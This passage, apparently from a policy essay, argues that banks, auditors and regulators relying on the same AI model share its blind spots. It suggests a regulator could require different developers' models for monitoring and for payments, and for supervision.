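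That protection is weaker when no firm knows what to look for, and a single institution can do little about market concentration. Choosing the most capable model is sensible for a bank even if its customers, auditor and regulator all choose the same one. A regulator could ask banks to use a different developer's model for monitoring than for making payments. It could also ask its own staff to use a different developer's model from the one they are supervising, since their reviews would otherwise share any blind spots that model has.
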